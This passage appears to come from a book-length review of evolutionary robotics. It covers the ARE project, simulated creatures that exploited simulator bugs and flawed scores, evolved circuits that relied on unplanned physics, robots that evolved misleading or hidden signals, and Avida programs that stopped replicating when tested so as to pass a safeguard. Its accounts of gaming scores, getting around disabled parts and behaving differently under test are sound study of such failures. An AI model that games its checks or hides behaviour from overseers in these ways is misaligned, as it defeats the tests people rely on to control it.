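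In 2024 the team published a first experiment that combined the two kinds of evolution, in a simpler form than this plan. Robots had to explore a square arena with sides of about two metres, and each robot's score was the share of floor tiles it visited. Ten separate simulated populations first produced a total of 500 designs. The team then built five of these, chosen for their scores and the novelty of their bodies.

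Each built robot first made ten attempts with the controller from its simulated twin. It then tried 80 variations on that controller and repeated the best one ten times. Its score was the average of those last ten attempts. The team ranked the five robots by this score and by how much their bodies changed when a program mutated their genotypes. The second measure favours robots whose offspring differ most from them, which helps evolution explore but makes the offspring harder to predict.

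The top four robots then founded ten new simulated populations. The best robot founded four, the second-best founded three, the third founded two and the fourth founded one. Each population started from mutated copies of its founder, so no built robot mated with a simulated one. The whole cycle ran four times and produced 20 physical robots.

ARE therefore closed the loop between hardware and simulation, but over only four physical generations of five robots each. The Cambridge system had built and scored ten generations of ten robots in each run. Before any learning in the real arena, ARE's second generation scored clearly better than the first, but the third scored worse than the second. The team suspected that the simulated stage had drifted towards robots that transferred badly to the real world. It saw an upward trend when it compared robots of the same rank across generations, but it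 called the results preliminary and wanted more generations and a second task.

### Plans beyond the laboratory

The original plan included a mock nuclear plant, but the robots in this experiment explored a tiled floor. Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* also mentions more distant goals, such as robot colonies for mining ore and for exploring or developing other planets and asteroids. A colony that evolved in such a place would need its own fabricator and a supply of plastic, motors, batteries and electronics. ARE's fabricator still needed someone to watch it in the laboratory, and on another planet nobody would be there to straighten a misplaced part.

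The long delay in reaching such a site would also change who controls reproduction. In York, a person could stop the robots from multiplying by switching off the printer or not loading organs. A remote fabricator with its own supplies would need a stop command that worked without anyone present, and ARE did not test one.

The project's engineering papers contain little about safety. Angus and colleagues mention it when explaining their choice of battery. They expected robots to run unattended and perhaps recharge themselves in the arena, which lithium-polymer batteries would have made too difficult, partly for safety reasons. They chose nickel-metal hydride instead, and later regretted how little power it supplied. Their paper does not describe a kill switch, a cap on the number of robots or a test for dangerous designs. The 2024 results add one operating rule, meant to protect the build,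 that the fabricator must halt after a serious fault and report it to the operator.

Eiben, one of the project's leaders, addressed the larger risks in separate work on ethics. There, Eiben and colleagues propose safety tests and recorders for future systems, and do not present them as equipment that ARE had installed.

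## Simulated creatures that exploited errors in their physics

ARE, like GOLEM before it, relied on simulation for speed, but a population that evolves in a simulator adapts to the simulator, including its errors. Karl Sims, who evolved animated creatures at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that created energy from nothing, even a rounding error.

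The fullest source for such cases is the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. They used mailing lists for researchers who work with evolution in software to ask for first-hand stories. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers, and the contributors became co-authors. Until then, researchers had mostly shared these stories by word of mouth, because they usually fix the bug and publish only the experiment that worked.

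The collection shows that exploits happen and how they work, but not how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Exploits could also be more common than the stories suggest, since researchers can report only the ones they notice. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution, which is plausible, but they leave measuring them to a future survey. Some surprises are also not exploits, such as an evolved table that did its job well enough to stay in use for nearly two decades.

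Some simulated creatures exploited a score that rewarded something the researchers did not want, while others exploited errors in the simulator's physics. Building the robot would expose a physics error, because the trick would stop working, but it would not expose a bad score, because a tall tower that scores well by falling over would also fall over in a real laboratory.

### Creatures that scored well by falling over

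Sims built his creatures from rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small network controlling the force at each joint. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to breed. For walking, he scored each creature on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the first creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them farther.

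The physics here was correct. A raised body has potential energy, which turns into kinetic energy as the body falls. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples over, its centre of mass moves about 5 metres sideways without any joint moving. Over a ten-second trial, that averages half a metre per second.

Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before its trial. The simulator switched off floor friction and the creature's muscles, ran until the creature's centre of mass stopped falling, and then started measuring. In a separate contest, where two creatures competed for a cube, he made taller creatures start farther away. Even so, some reached the cube by falling forward onto it.

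Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

Krcah then changed the jumping score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy "head" on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

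The new score was based on only one block of the body. Sims appears to have measured jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at the time. Krcah's pole creature would have scored very low on that measure, because some part of it was always near the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not say how Krcah finally solved the problem.

Scores for other kinds of design have the same weakness. In one of the collection's examples, evolution produced a system of lenses that was twice as good as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to rule out. The encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Robotics* describes the method as highly general because it needs only a specification of the task to produce a body or a controller. An evolutionary program has only the score, so it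 can't fill gaps in the specification with common sense as a human engineer would. Evolved software has also exploited badly written tests, both in the program-repair system GenProg and among the digital organisms of Avida.

### Creatures that gained energy from the simulator

Some of Sims's swimmers evolved to exploit an error in the physics. A simulator calculates movement in short time steps, and Sims at first used the Euler method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. The resulting errors are small when a creature moves slowly, but these swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up to extra energy and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

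A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, and h the length of a time step. Let ω be how fast the spring should oscillate, in radians per second. The explicit Euler method calculates the next position and velocity from the current ones:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

For each kilogram of weight, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

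new energy = (1 + (hω)²) × old energy

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever, but the simulated one gains some at every step. If hω is 0.2, the simulator takes about 31 steps per oscillation, and the energy grows by 4% per step. After 100 steps, or about three oscillations, the energy has grown by a factor of about 50 (1.04^100).

Fast movements gain far more energy than slow ones. If the spring oscillates ten times more slowly, it gains only about 4% over the same 100 steps. Light parts on strong joints can oscillate quickly, so small, twitching parts were a good way to collect this energy. Halving the step length cuts the gain over the same period from about 50-fold to about 7-fold but doubles the number of calculations. These figures do not estimate how much Sims's swimmers gained, because his creatures were more complicated than a spring and drag from the water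 removed some of their energy.

Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the steps to match. He also had to fix the collision code, because creatures evolving to jump were launching themselves into the air by hitting two of their own corners together in a certain way. Once he had corrected these errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

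Nearly two decades later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of soft cells. Evolved bodies had not become obviously more complex since Sims's work, possibly because most were made of rigid parts. To save computing time, the soft-robot simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

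A robot's body therefore affected how accurately the simulator tested it. Similarly, in GOLEM, simple machines had finished their trials sooner and so reproduced sooner. Cheney and colleagues changed how the simulator chose its time steps, added damping where robots touched the ground, and raised the minimum size of a robot. The change to the time steps reduced how far cells sank into the ground, but the minimum size only excluded the bodies best able to exploit the error. The same system produced robots that crawled like inchworms or galloped a little like horses.

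### An aircraft brake and a climbable wall

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to bring the plane to a smooth stop. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations to find good solutions, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

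He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. It stored the force on the aircraft in a limited amount of memory, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter after its last digit. The evolved software created such an enormous force that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and the software received a perfect score.

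This exploit would have been far more dangerous in the real world than the others. A vibrating soft robot would probably just have failed to move, but Feldt's software would have commanded a violent stop. Software can score almost perfectly in simulation and still fail in the worst possible way. Lehman and colleagues do not describe how Feldt repaired the simulator. A check that stopped the simulation whenever a number became too large would have caught this error. Feldt later proposed using evolution to look for bugs in software, and his work influenced a field now known as search-based software engineering.

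The video game NERO, released in 2005, lets players train robots that evolve while the game is running. Players can put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine. After the team closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls as intended.

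People could spot these exploits because the behaviour or the score looked wrong. Lehman and colleagues recommend watching simulated solutions regularly and looking for loopholes as an adversary would. This works well for a robot walking up a wall, but less well for one whose feet grip the floor slightly too strongly, because its movement looks normal.

Fixing bugs as they appear can also take a long time. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution produced one with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke another law of physics, and they gave up the collaboration.

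### Selecting designs by an imperfect score

A simulator can mislead its users even without a major bug. Suppose it scores 1,000 designs, with a different error for each. Suppose true quality and simulator error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A design's score is its quality plus its error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 2.3.

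The winner is still much better than the average design, but only half as good as its score suggests. Choosing by true quality would have found a design with a quality of about 3.2. Searching more designs increases both the winner's true quality and its error. The error is about 1.1 with 10 designs and about 3.4 with a million.

Averaging repeated trials reduces only errors that vary between trials, such as the measurement noise in the Cambridge experiments with glued cubes. Repeating a simulation does not help if the same error occurs every time a given design is tested.

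Real simulators can be worse than this calculation suggests. In a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs only about once in 3.5 million designs. Feldt's simulator could give a terrible design a nearly perfect score, and even a few designs with errors that large would dominate the top of the ranking. Evolution also selects repeatedly, and offspring inherit whatever feature caused an error in their parents' scores, so later generations can exploit it further.

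### Why the reality gap is hard to close

The reality gap includes both exploits and ordinary inaccuracies. GOLEM's limbs slipped on a real floor because of an error in the friction model, and later projects have had similar friction problems. The gap also arises when motors behave differently from the simulated ones, limbs collide in ways the simulator handles badly, or connections break. Selection tends to widen the gap, because designs that benefit from these errors score higher.

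Simulation errors are easier to correct when a robot's body stays the same, because engineers can measure its motors and its grip on the floor, then adjust the simulator to match. If the body evolves, every new robot may touch the ground in a different way. Robots that drag themselves along have shown a larger gap between simulation and reality than robots that walk. The ARE team also found such differences when it built six robots with similar simulated scores. A more detailed simulator might help, but it takes longer to run, which limits how many designs evolution can try.

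### Adding noise

One remedy is to randomly vary parts of the simulation, such as a robot's sensor readings, movements or starting position. A design that depends on an exact coincidence will then score well only occasionally. Sims's jumpers needed two corners to meet in a particular way, so small random changes might have made their trick less reliable.

Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested this remedy in 1995. They simulated a two-wheeled robot with different amounts of noise, evolved controllers that had to avoid obstacles or find a light, and then tried them on the real robot. The simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the noise was about as strong as in reality, so researchers still had to measure the real robot to set the right amount.

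Noise does not remove an error that occurs reliably. It would probably not have stopped the soft robots from vibrating, because the simulator gave every small body long time steps. It also would not have fixed Feldt's simulator, where any force of a certain very large size could roll over to zero. The 1995 experiment used a simple robot with a fixed body, so it does not show how much noise a population of changing bodies would need.

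### Varying the simulator

Researchers can also test each design in several versions of the simulator that differ in friction, weight or motor strength. An exploit then has to work in all of them to keep a high average score. In the example with 1,000 designs, suppose the score is the average from four simulators with independent errors. The winner's error falls from 2.3 to about 0.7, and its true quality rises from 2.3 to about 2.9.

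Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to train robot arms to open a drawer and to fit a swinging peg into a hole. They trained the controllers across a range of simulated conditions and used a few trials on real robots to adjust the range. The skills worked on the real arms, but the arms' bodies did not evolve and the real trials were part of the method, so this is not evidence that varying the simulator is enough by itself.

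Averaging scores across simulators helps only if the simulators make different mistakes. If they all leave out the gaps between floor tiles, the average will not show which robots get stuck in those gaps. Four copies of Feldt's simulator with different aircraft weights would all have had the same limit on how large a number could be.

### Feeding physical tests back into selection

Some researchers avoid simulation. Jelisavcic and colleagues point to experiments from the 1990s that tested every evolved controller on a physical robot. Later work used several robots at once, which can in theory speed up evolution in proportion to the number of robots. But the robots' bodies did not evolve in these experiments, and testing evolved bodies this way means building every one of them.

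A cheaper option is to simulate many designs and build only a few. In the example with 1,000 designs, suppose engineers build the ten with the highest simulated scores and can measure their true quality perfectly. The best of those ten has a quality of about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.3 for the design that scored highest in simulation. Ten physical tests therefore recover most of the quality lost to the simulator's errors. This works less well if all ten designs exploit those errors.

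Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux used physical tests to guide evolution in 2012. Their program rewarded controllers for performing well and for being likely to behave the same way in reality as in simulation. It tested a few controllers physically and used the results to predict how well others would transfer. With about ten experiments on the physical robot, they found controllers that worked well for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker.

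The ARE team also discusses selecting robots by how closely their simulated and real scores match. This criterion alone could favour a robot that performs equally badly in both settings, so selection has to take performance into account too. Selecting for a close match could also change what kind of robot evolves. The team suggests that robots with sensors tend to transfer better from simulation to reality because they can correct their movements, while robots without sensors may be easier to train.

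Physical results can improve the simulator too. In one earlier project described by the ARE team, researchers evolved robots in simulation, then manually built the best ones and updated the simulator's constraints. When they restarted evolution from the best robots, the simulated robots behaved more like the real ones. ARE's own later generations did not always transfer better than earlier ones.

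Physical tests still measure performance only under the conditions of the test. ARE's wheeled robots got trapped on the edges of floor tiles and might have done better on a smooth floor, and Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit depended on the individual chip it ran on. Physical tests also cannot fix a poorly designed scoring rule. If Krcah had built his pole creature, it could have scored highly for jumping on a real floor.

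### Robot simulation in 2025 and 2026

*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) lists poor transfer to physical machines among the main obstacles remaining after 30 years of automatic robot design, along with slow testing and a tendency to settle too early on simple bodies or clumsy behaviour. The researchers trained the controllers of many simulated robots at the same time and scored each body only after its controller had finished learning. They also built one of the evolved robots, which kept the behaviour it had learned in simulation. This shows that transfer is possible, but one robot is too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

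Their simulator was differentiable, as in the newer methods that Wang and colleagues review in their 2025 survey, so a program could calculate the effect of small changes. The simulator runs a trial and calculates a loss, for example from how far the robot travelled. The program then works backwards through the trial, using the chain rule to find how each action and some features of the body affected the loss. It can then change them to improve performance.

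This makes learning much more efficient, but the calculation includes the simulator's errors as well as its accurate physics. If an integration error makes a simulated robot faster when it twitches slightly, the program will increase the twitching. The survey also describes methods that replace a hand-written simulator with a model learned from data. Such a model can also be wrong, especially about movements that were rare in its training data, and its errors may be harder to find than a bug in code.

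In 2026, Guo and colleagues' best object-turner worked when built, but much more slowly than in simulation. Researchers have tested that year's Oslo walkers and soft-bodied robots from Kriegman's laboratory only in simulation, so the size of their reality gap is unknown.

The ARE team has proposed giving each robot a model of its own reality gap so that it could adjust to differences between simulation and reality and to wear in its parts, but this remains an idea for future research.

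## Evolved machines that got around disabled parts and used unplanned physics

Correcting a simulator removes only the solutions that depended on its errors. Evolution has also produced machines that used ordinary mechanics or electronics to do what their designers thought they had ruled out. Better simulation would not have prevented these solutions, and some of them evolved in real circuits without a simulator.

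### Disabled motors and a robot on its back

Ecarlat's team wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design of each type, and the arm learned to push the box, pick it up and even throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily.

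Evolution produced a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the closed gripper closer to the box, and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The box forced the fingers apart and stuck between them, and the arm could then carry it to many places. Lehman and colleagues do not state whether the arm was simulated or real. A hard enough push can open a real gripper too, but how firmly the box then stays in place depends on friction, which simulators often model inaccurately.

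David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks in a simulator to move an arm called OSCAR-6 to a target in mid-air. After they changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug in the new version had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks slowly moved the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot. A person can turn a swivel chair with a similar jerk, without touching the floor. The networks repeated the movement until the arm reached the target.

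Both disabled parts could still move when something else pushed them. OSCAR-6 had lost its main motor, but the joint evidently still turned. A bolt through the joint would have prevented this workaround, and welding the gripper's fingers together would have prevented the other one.

Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking with a broken leg or motor. They grouped simulated gaits by the percentage of time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of percentages. The team thought 0% for all six feet was impossible, but evolution produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The score ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot could start on its feet. The physical robot used the simulated gaits to adapt to damage in under two minutes, but the elbow-walker that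 Lehman and colleagues describe was simulated.

A simulated humanoid later did something similar, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes. Batra's team combined a search for varied gaits with reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. The task normally ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. When the team removed this rule, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet. The rule had blocked such gaits because it set a minimum torso height, whichever parts the robot used to move.

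### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set up 100 cells in one corner of the chip.

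The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock, or with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson provided neither. Many people thought the task impossible. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

A computer loaded each design onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages at the two frequencies. The measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a useless design that copied its input straight to its output would have received a small score, and evolution would have got stuck there. Thompson calibrated the score beforehand so that such designs scored zero.

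Thompson evolved a population of 50 designs for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100. None of the about 250,000 designs could have damaged the chip, because no setting of its cells can connect two outputs. Thompson therefore did not need to check genotypes before loading them.

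To learn how the final circuit worked, Thompson traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on one. A program then held these cells at a constant value, one at a time, and released any whose loss made the circuit worse. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit, although its own signal went nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, say the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

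The chip's temperature varied by about 5°C either side of 31.2°C while the circuit evolved, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. Nobody had planned for the circuit to rely on the temperature of the room, but no test had penalised designs that did.

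### A radio instead of an oscillator

Bird and Layzell describe an experiment that was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, at 25 kHz. Layzell built a board of programmable switches and plugged in ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing. Early runs that rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore rewarded any output, including noise:

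score = a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (target − |target − f|)

Here, a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, the target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The lowest and highest frequencies come from 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, so steadier signals score better. At 60 Hz or below, the score equals a. The formula does not distinguish signals the circuit generates from signals it picks up from outside.

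Bird and Layzell report 20 runs but don't give the number of generations. Ten runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady just long enough for the test. A longer test would probably have given them lower scores. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone held a hand near them.

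The successful oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but once the computer had reloaded them, they worked whether the iron was on or off. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it, which made it part of the circuit.

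A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. A simulator contains only the effects its programmer puts in, and few programmers would include a nearby computer. Dharna and colleagues conclude from such cases that a system will go outside its intended limits whenever doing so achieves its goal. This conclusion is too strong, because half of Layzell's runs produced the oscillator he wanted, although some of those oscillators also depended on their surroundings.

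### Robots that misled or hid from competitors

Evolved robots can also exploit other robots. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations, then ran evolved controllers on real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones. The robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food while avoiding poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked losing its place.

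The signals that evolved depended on how the researchers chose the parents and formed the groups. When they bred from the best individual robots and grouped unrelated robots together, the robots evolved to shine their blue lights far from the food. In 17 of 20 repetitions, robots were still attracted to blue light, so the false signals probably drew competitors away. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. When the researchers bred from the best groups, or put genetically identical robots together, the robots evolved to give useful signals near the food or the poison.

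The false signals did not require a plan. Each robot's controller was a network with 30 connections. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, and robots evolved to approach blue light. Robots that then flashed away from the food had less competition for it.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied how simulated robots came to hide the location of food. The amount of information in their blue light peaked at generation 16, then fell as robots stopped lighting up near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% still did so more than half the time. The light never became completely uninformative because, as it became a poorer guide, robots responded to it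 less. Lighting up near the food was then less of a disadvantage, and selection against it weakened.

Some robots kept the food to themselves in another way. They lit up after finding it but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. Lehman and colleagues know of this only through a personal communication, so the evidence is weaker than for the published results.

These experiments give some support to Eiben and colleagues' concern that a population might stop sharing its data. If accurate reports reduce a robot's chance of reproducing, selection will favour robots that report less. A compulsory recorder would avoid part of this problem, because mutation could not switch it off. The robots could still evolve to move in ways that hide information from the recorder, just as the robots behind the food kept their lights out of view.

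### Removing a part and removing an ability

Disabling a part does not reliably remove an ability, because the remaining parts may still provide it. Likewise, if people shut down one means of reproduction, robots that have another could still reproduce. Removing a part sometimes works, and disabling the blue lights ended false signalling by light because a robot's only other outputs drove its tracks. A collection of surprises is unlikely to include such successes.

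A restriction on the result is harder to get around than a restriction on one way of producing it. The humanoid's minimum torso height excluded crawling, gliding and every other gait with a low torso, including gaits nobody had thought of. A simulator can measure the result and end a trial at once, but a robot in a reactor or on another planet would need a reliable sensor and a working stop mechanism to enforce such a rule.

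Engineers can also test whether disabling a part removes an ability by running evolution afterward to see if the ability returns. Ecarlat's gripper experiment was in effect such a test. However, failing to find the ability is only weak evidence that it is gone. OSCAR-6 took five times as long to learn its task without the main motor, so engineers who stopped the test after the usual time might have wrongly concluded that the arm was safely disabled.

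Physical tests reveal unplanned effects only under the conditions tested, as with ARE's robots on their tiled floor. A robot that passes a safety test in one laboratory could depend on that laboratory's floor, temperature or electrical noise, and its examiners would not know which to vary.

Designers can limit such dependencies by restricting what evolution may build. In ordinary digital circuits, a clock gives every cell time to settle before the next step, so small differences between chips rarely matter. Thompson left out the clock so that evolution could use the chip's full physical behaviour. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand, but think the constraints also remove the advantages of unconventional designs.

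### Fragile solutions and adaptable populations

One reply to these worries is that solutions that depend on chance features of their surroundings tend to fail elsewhere. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another area of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. It also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found that evolved circuits were much more fragile on modern chips. Such experiments had largely stopped after the maker of Thompson's chip discontinued it, because later manufacturers kept the format of their configuration files secret. Whitley's team used a chip whose format other engineers had worked out, and evolved an oscillator in 100 generations. When they loaded it onto three more chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third oscillated at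 a different frequency. On the original chip, the oscillator eventually stopped when heated to 62°C, and it took several minutes to start after refrigeration at 7°C. It recovered both times once the chip returned to its normal temperature.

Fragility could keep some unwanted behaviour from spreading far beyond the place where it evolved, but solutions that rely on basic mechanics, such as turning an arm by inertia, should work in many places. Fragility also makes evolved machines less dependable, including any that people use in a safeguard.

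A population can also recover when its best design fails. When Thompson moved his circuit to the new area of the chip, another member of the final population was already within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds per test, the population had a perfect circuit again, so a safeguard that relied on the fragility of one design would have failed within a day.

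Engineers also have good reasons to make evolved designs less fragile. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so only designs that worked on all of them would score well. Whitley and colleagues say he later devised an artificial test environment for this, called the Evolvatron. Circuits evolved this way should work in more places, and so should any unplanned effect that works under all the test conditions.

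## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Thompson's circuits came to depend on a room temperature that changed little while they evolved. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had a similar problem with a test whose conditions never changed. He wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant and deleted the faster ones. The population evolved to pass the test and sped up anyway. This is the closest documented case of evolution defeating a safeguard on reproduction, although Ofria was trying to isolate a scientific effect and no danger was involved.

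### How Avida works

The programs ran in Avida, a platform that Ofria, Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each digital organism is a short program with its own simulated processor. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes the genotype as a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. To reproduce, an organism copies its instructions one at a time into a new region of memory and then splits off the copy. Copying occasionally produces a mutation, in which a random instruction replaces the correct one.

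*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* explains that organisms compete for memory because each newborn is put in a random place and replaces whatever was there. Programs that copy themselves slowly therefore tend to disappear. Researchers do not choose the parents, but they can give organisms extra processor time for performing a task, usually a logical operation on two 32-bit numbers. The extra time lets an organism finish copying itself sooner.

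These rewards can produce complicated programs. In one experiment, organisms earned small bonuses for simple operations and a large one for checking, bit by bit, whether two numbers matched. According to Discover (2005), organisms evolved the matching ability in 23 of 50 runs, each time in a different way, but never when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler operations. The shortest program Ofria could write for the task had 19 lines. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved programs used between 17 and 43 instructions.

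### Deleting the faster mutants

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A genotype that copies itself quickly can lose to a slower one if mutations ruin most of its offspring. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), which Ofria co-wrote, confirmed that selection favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, which need not contain the fastest genotype. To study robustness to mutation separately, Ofria had to keep organisms from replicating faster by learning new tasks.

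He therefore set Avida to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a test environment. Avida deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and added the others to the population. Replication rates stayed level at first, as he expected, and then began to rise.

Organisms received numbers as inputs. These numbers varied in the main population, but Ofria had kept them the same in every test. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers. Once in the main population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than their parents.

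A program this short can respond to a test without anything like understanding it. Fortuna explains that some Avida instructions skip the next instruction, or jump to another part of the program, depending on the numbers the organism holds. The same genotype can therefore run different instructions when it receives different inputs. Suppose one mutation speeds up replication everywhere, and another speeds it up except when the first input is the number used in the test. Avida deletes every organism with the first mutation and keeps those with the second. Over many generations, the test selected for organisms that behaved differently when tested. Ofria described them to Discover as saying "Let's play dead", though the process required no intention.

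Discover reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers, while Lehman and colleagues write that they appeared not to replicate at all. Either behavior would have kept them from being removed, because Ofria's rule removed only organisms that replicated faster than their parents. If he had also removed organisms that failed to replicate, he would still have missed any that stopped processing numbers but copied themselves at the old speed.

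Both accounts come from Ofria, a co-author of the 2018 collection. They agree on the main events, but neither gives the number of runs, the number of generations or the code that evolved.

### Randomised inputs

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the main population, so the organisms could no longer identify the test by its numbers. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded task only some of the time. They could use the random inputs to vary their behavior, for example by performing the task only when the first input was an even number.

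Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs the task half the time. It has a 50% chance of skipping the task during the test, in which case it looks no faster than its parent and survives. In the main population, it still performs the task about half the time and gains some of the extra speed.

Suppose a variant performs the task with probability p on each occasion, and a test detects the variant only if it performs the task during that test. The variant passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, passes all k tests with probability (1 − p)^k.

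The last column of the table shows a cost of repeating tests. It assumes that each test wrongly rejects 1% of harmless newborns.

| How often the variant performs the task | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests | Tests needed to cut that chance below 1% | Harmless newborns rejected by that many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 7 | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 44 | 36% |
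| 1% | 99% | 90% | 459 | 99% |

A single test is even weaker than the table suggests. Ofria tested only mutants, so once a variant had passed, its exact copies entered the population untested. Mutation can also produce the same variant many times, and only one has to pass. With p = 0.5 and seven tests, a variant has a 1 in 128 chance of passing, but if it arises 100 times, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. If it arises 1,000 times, keeping that chance below 1% takes 17 tests each time. The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of attempts, but quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer.

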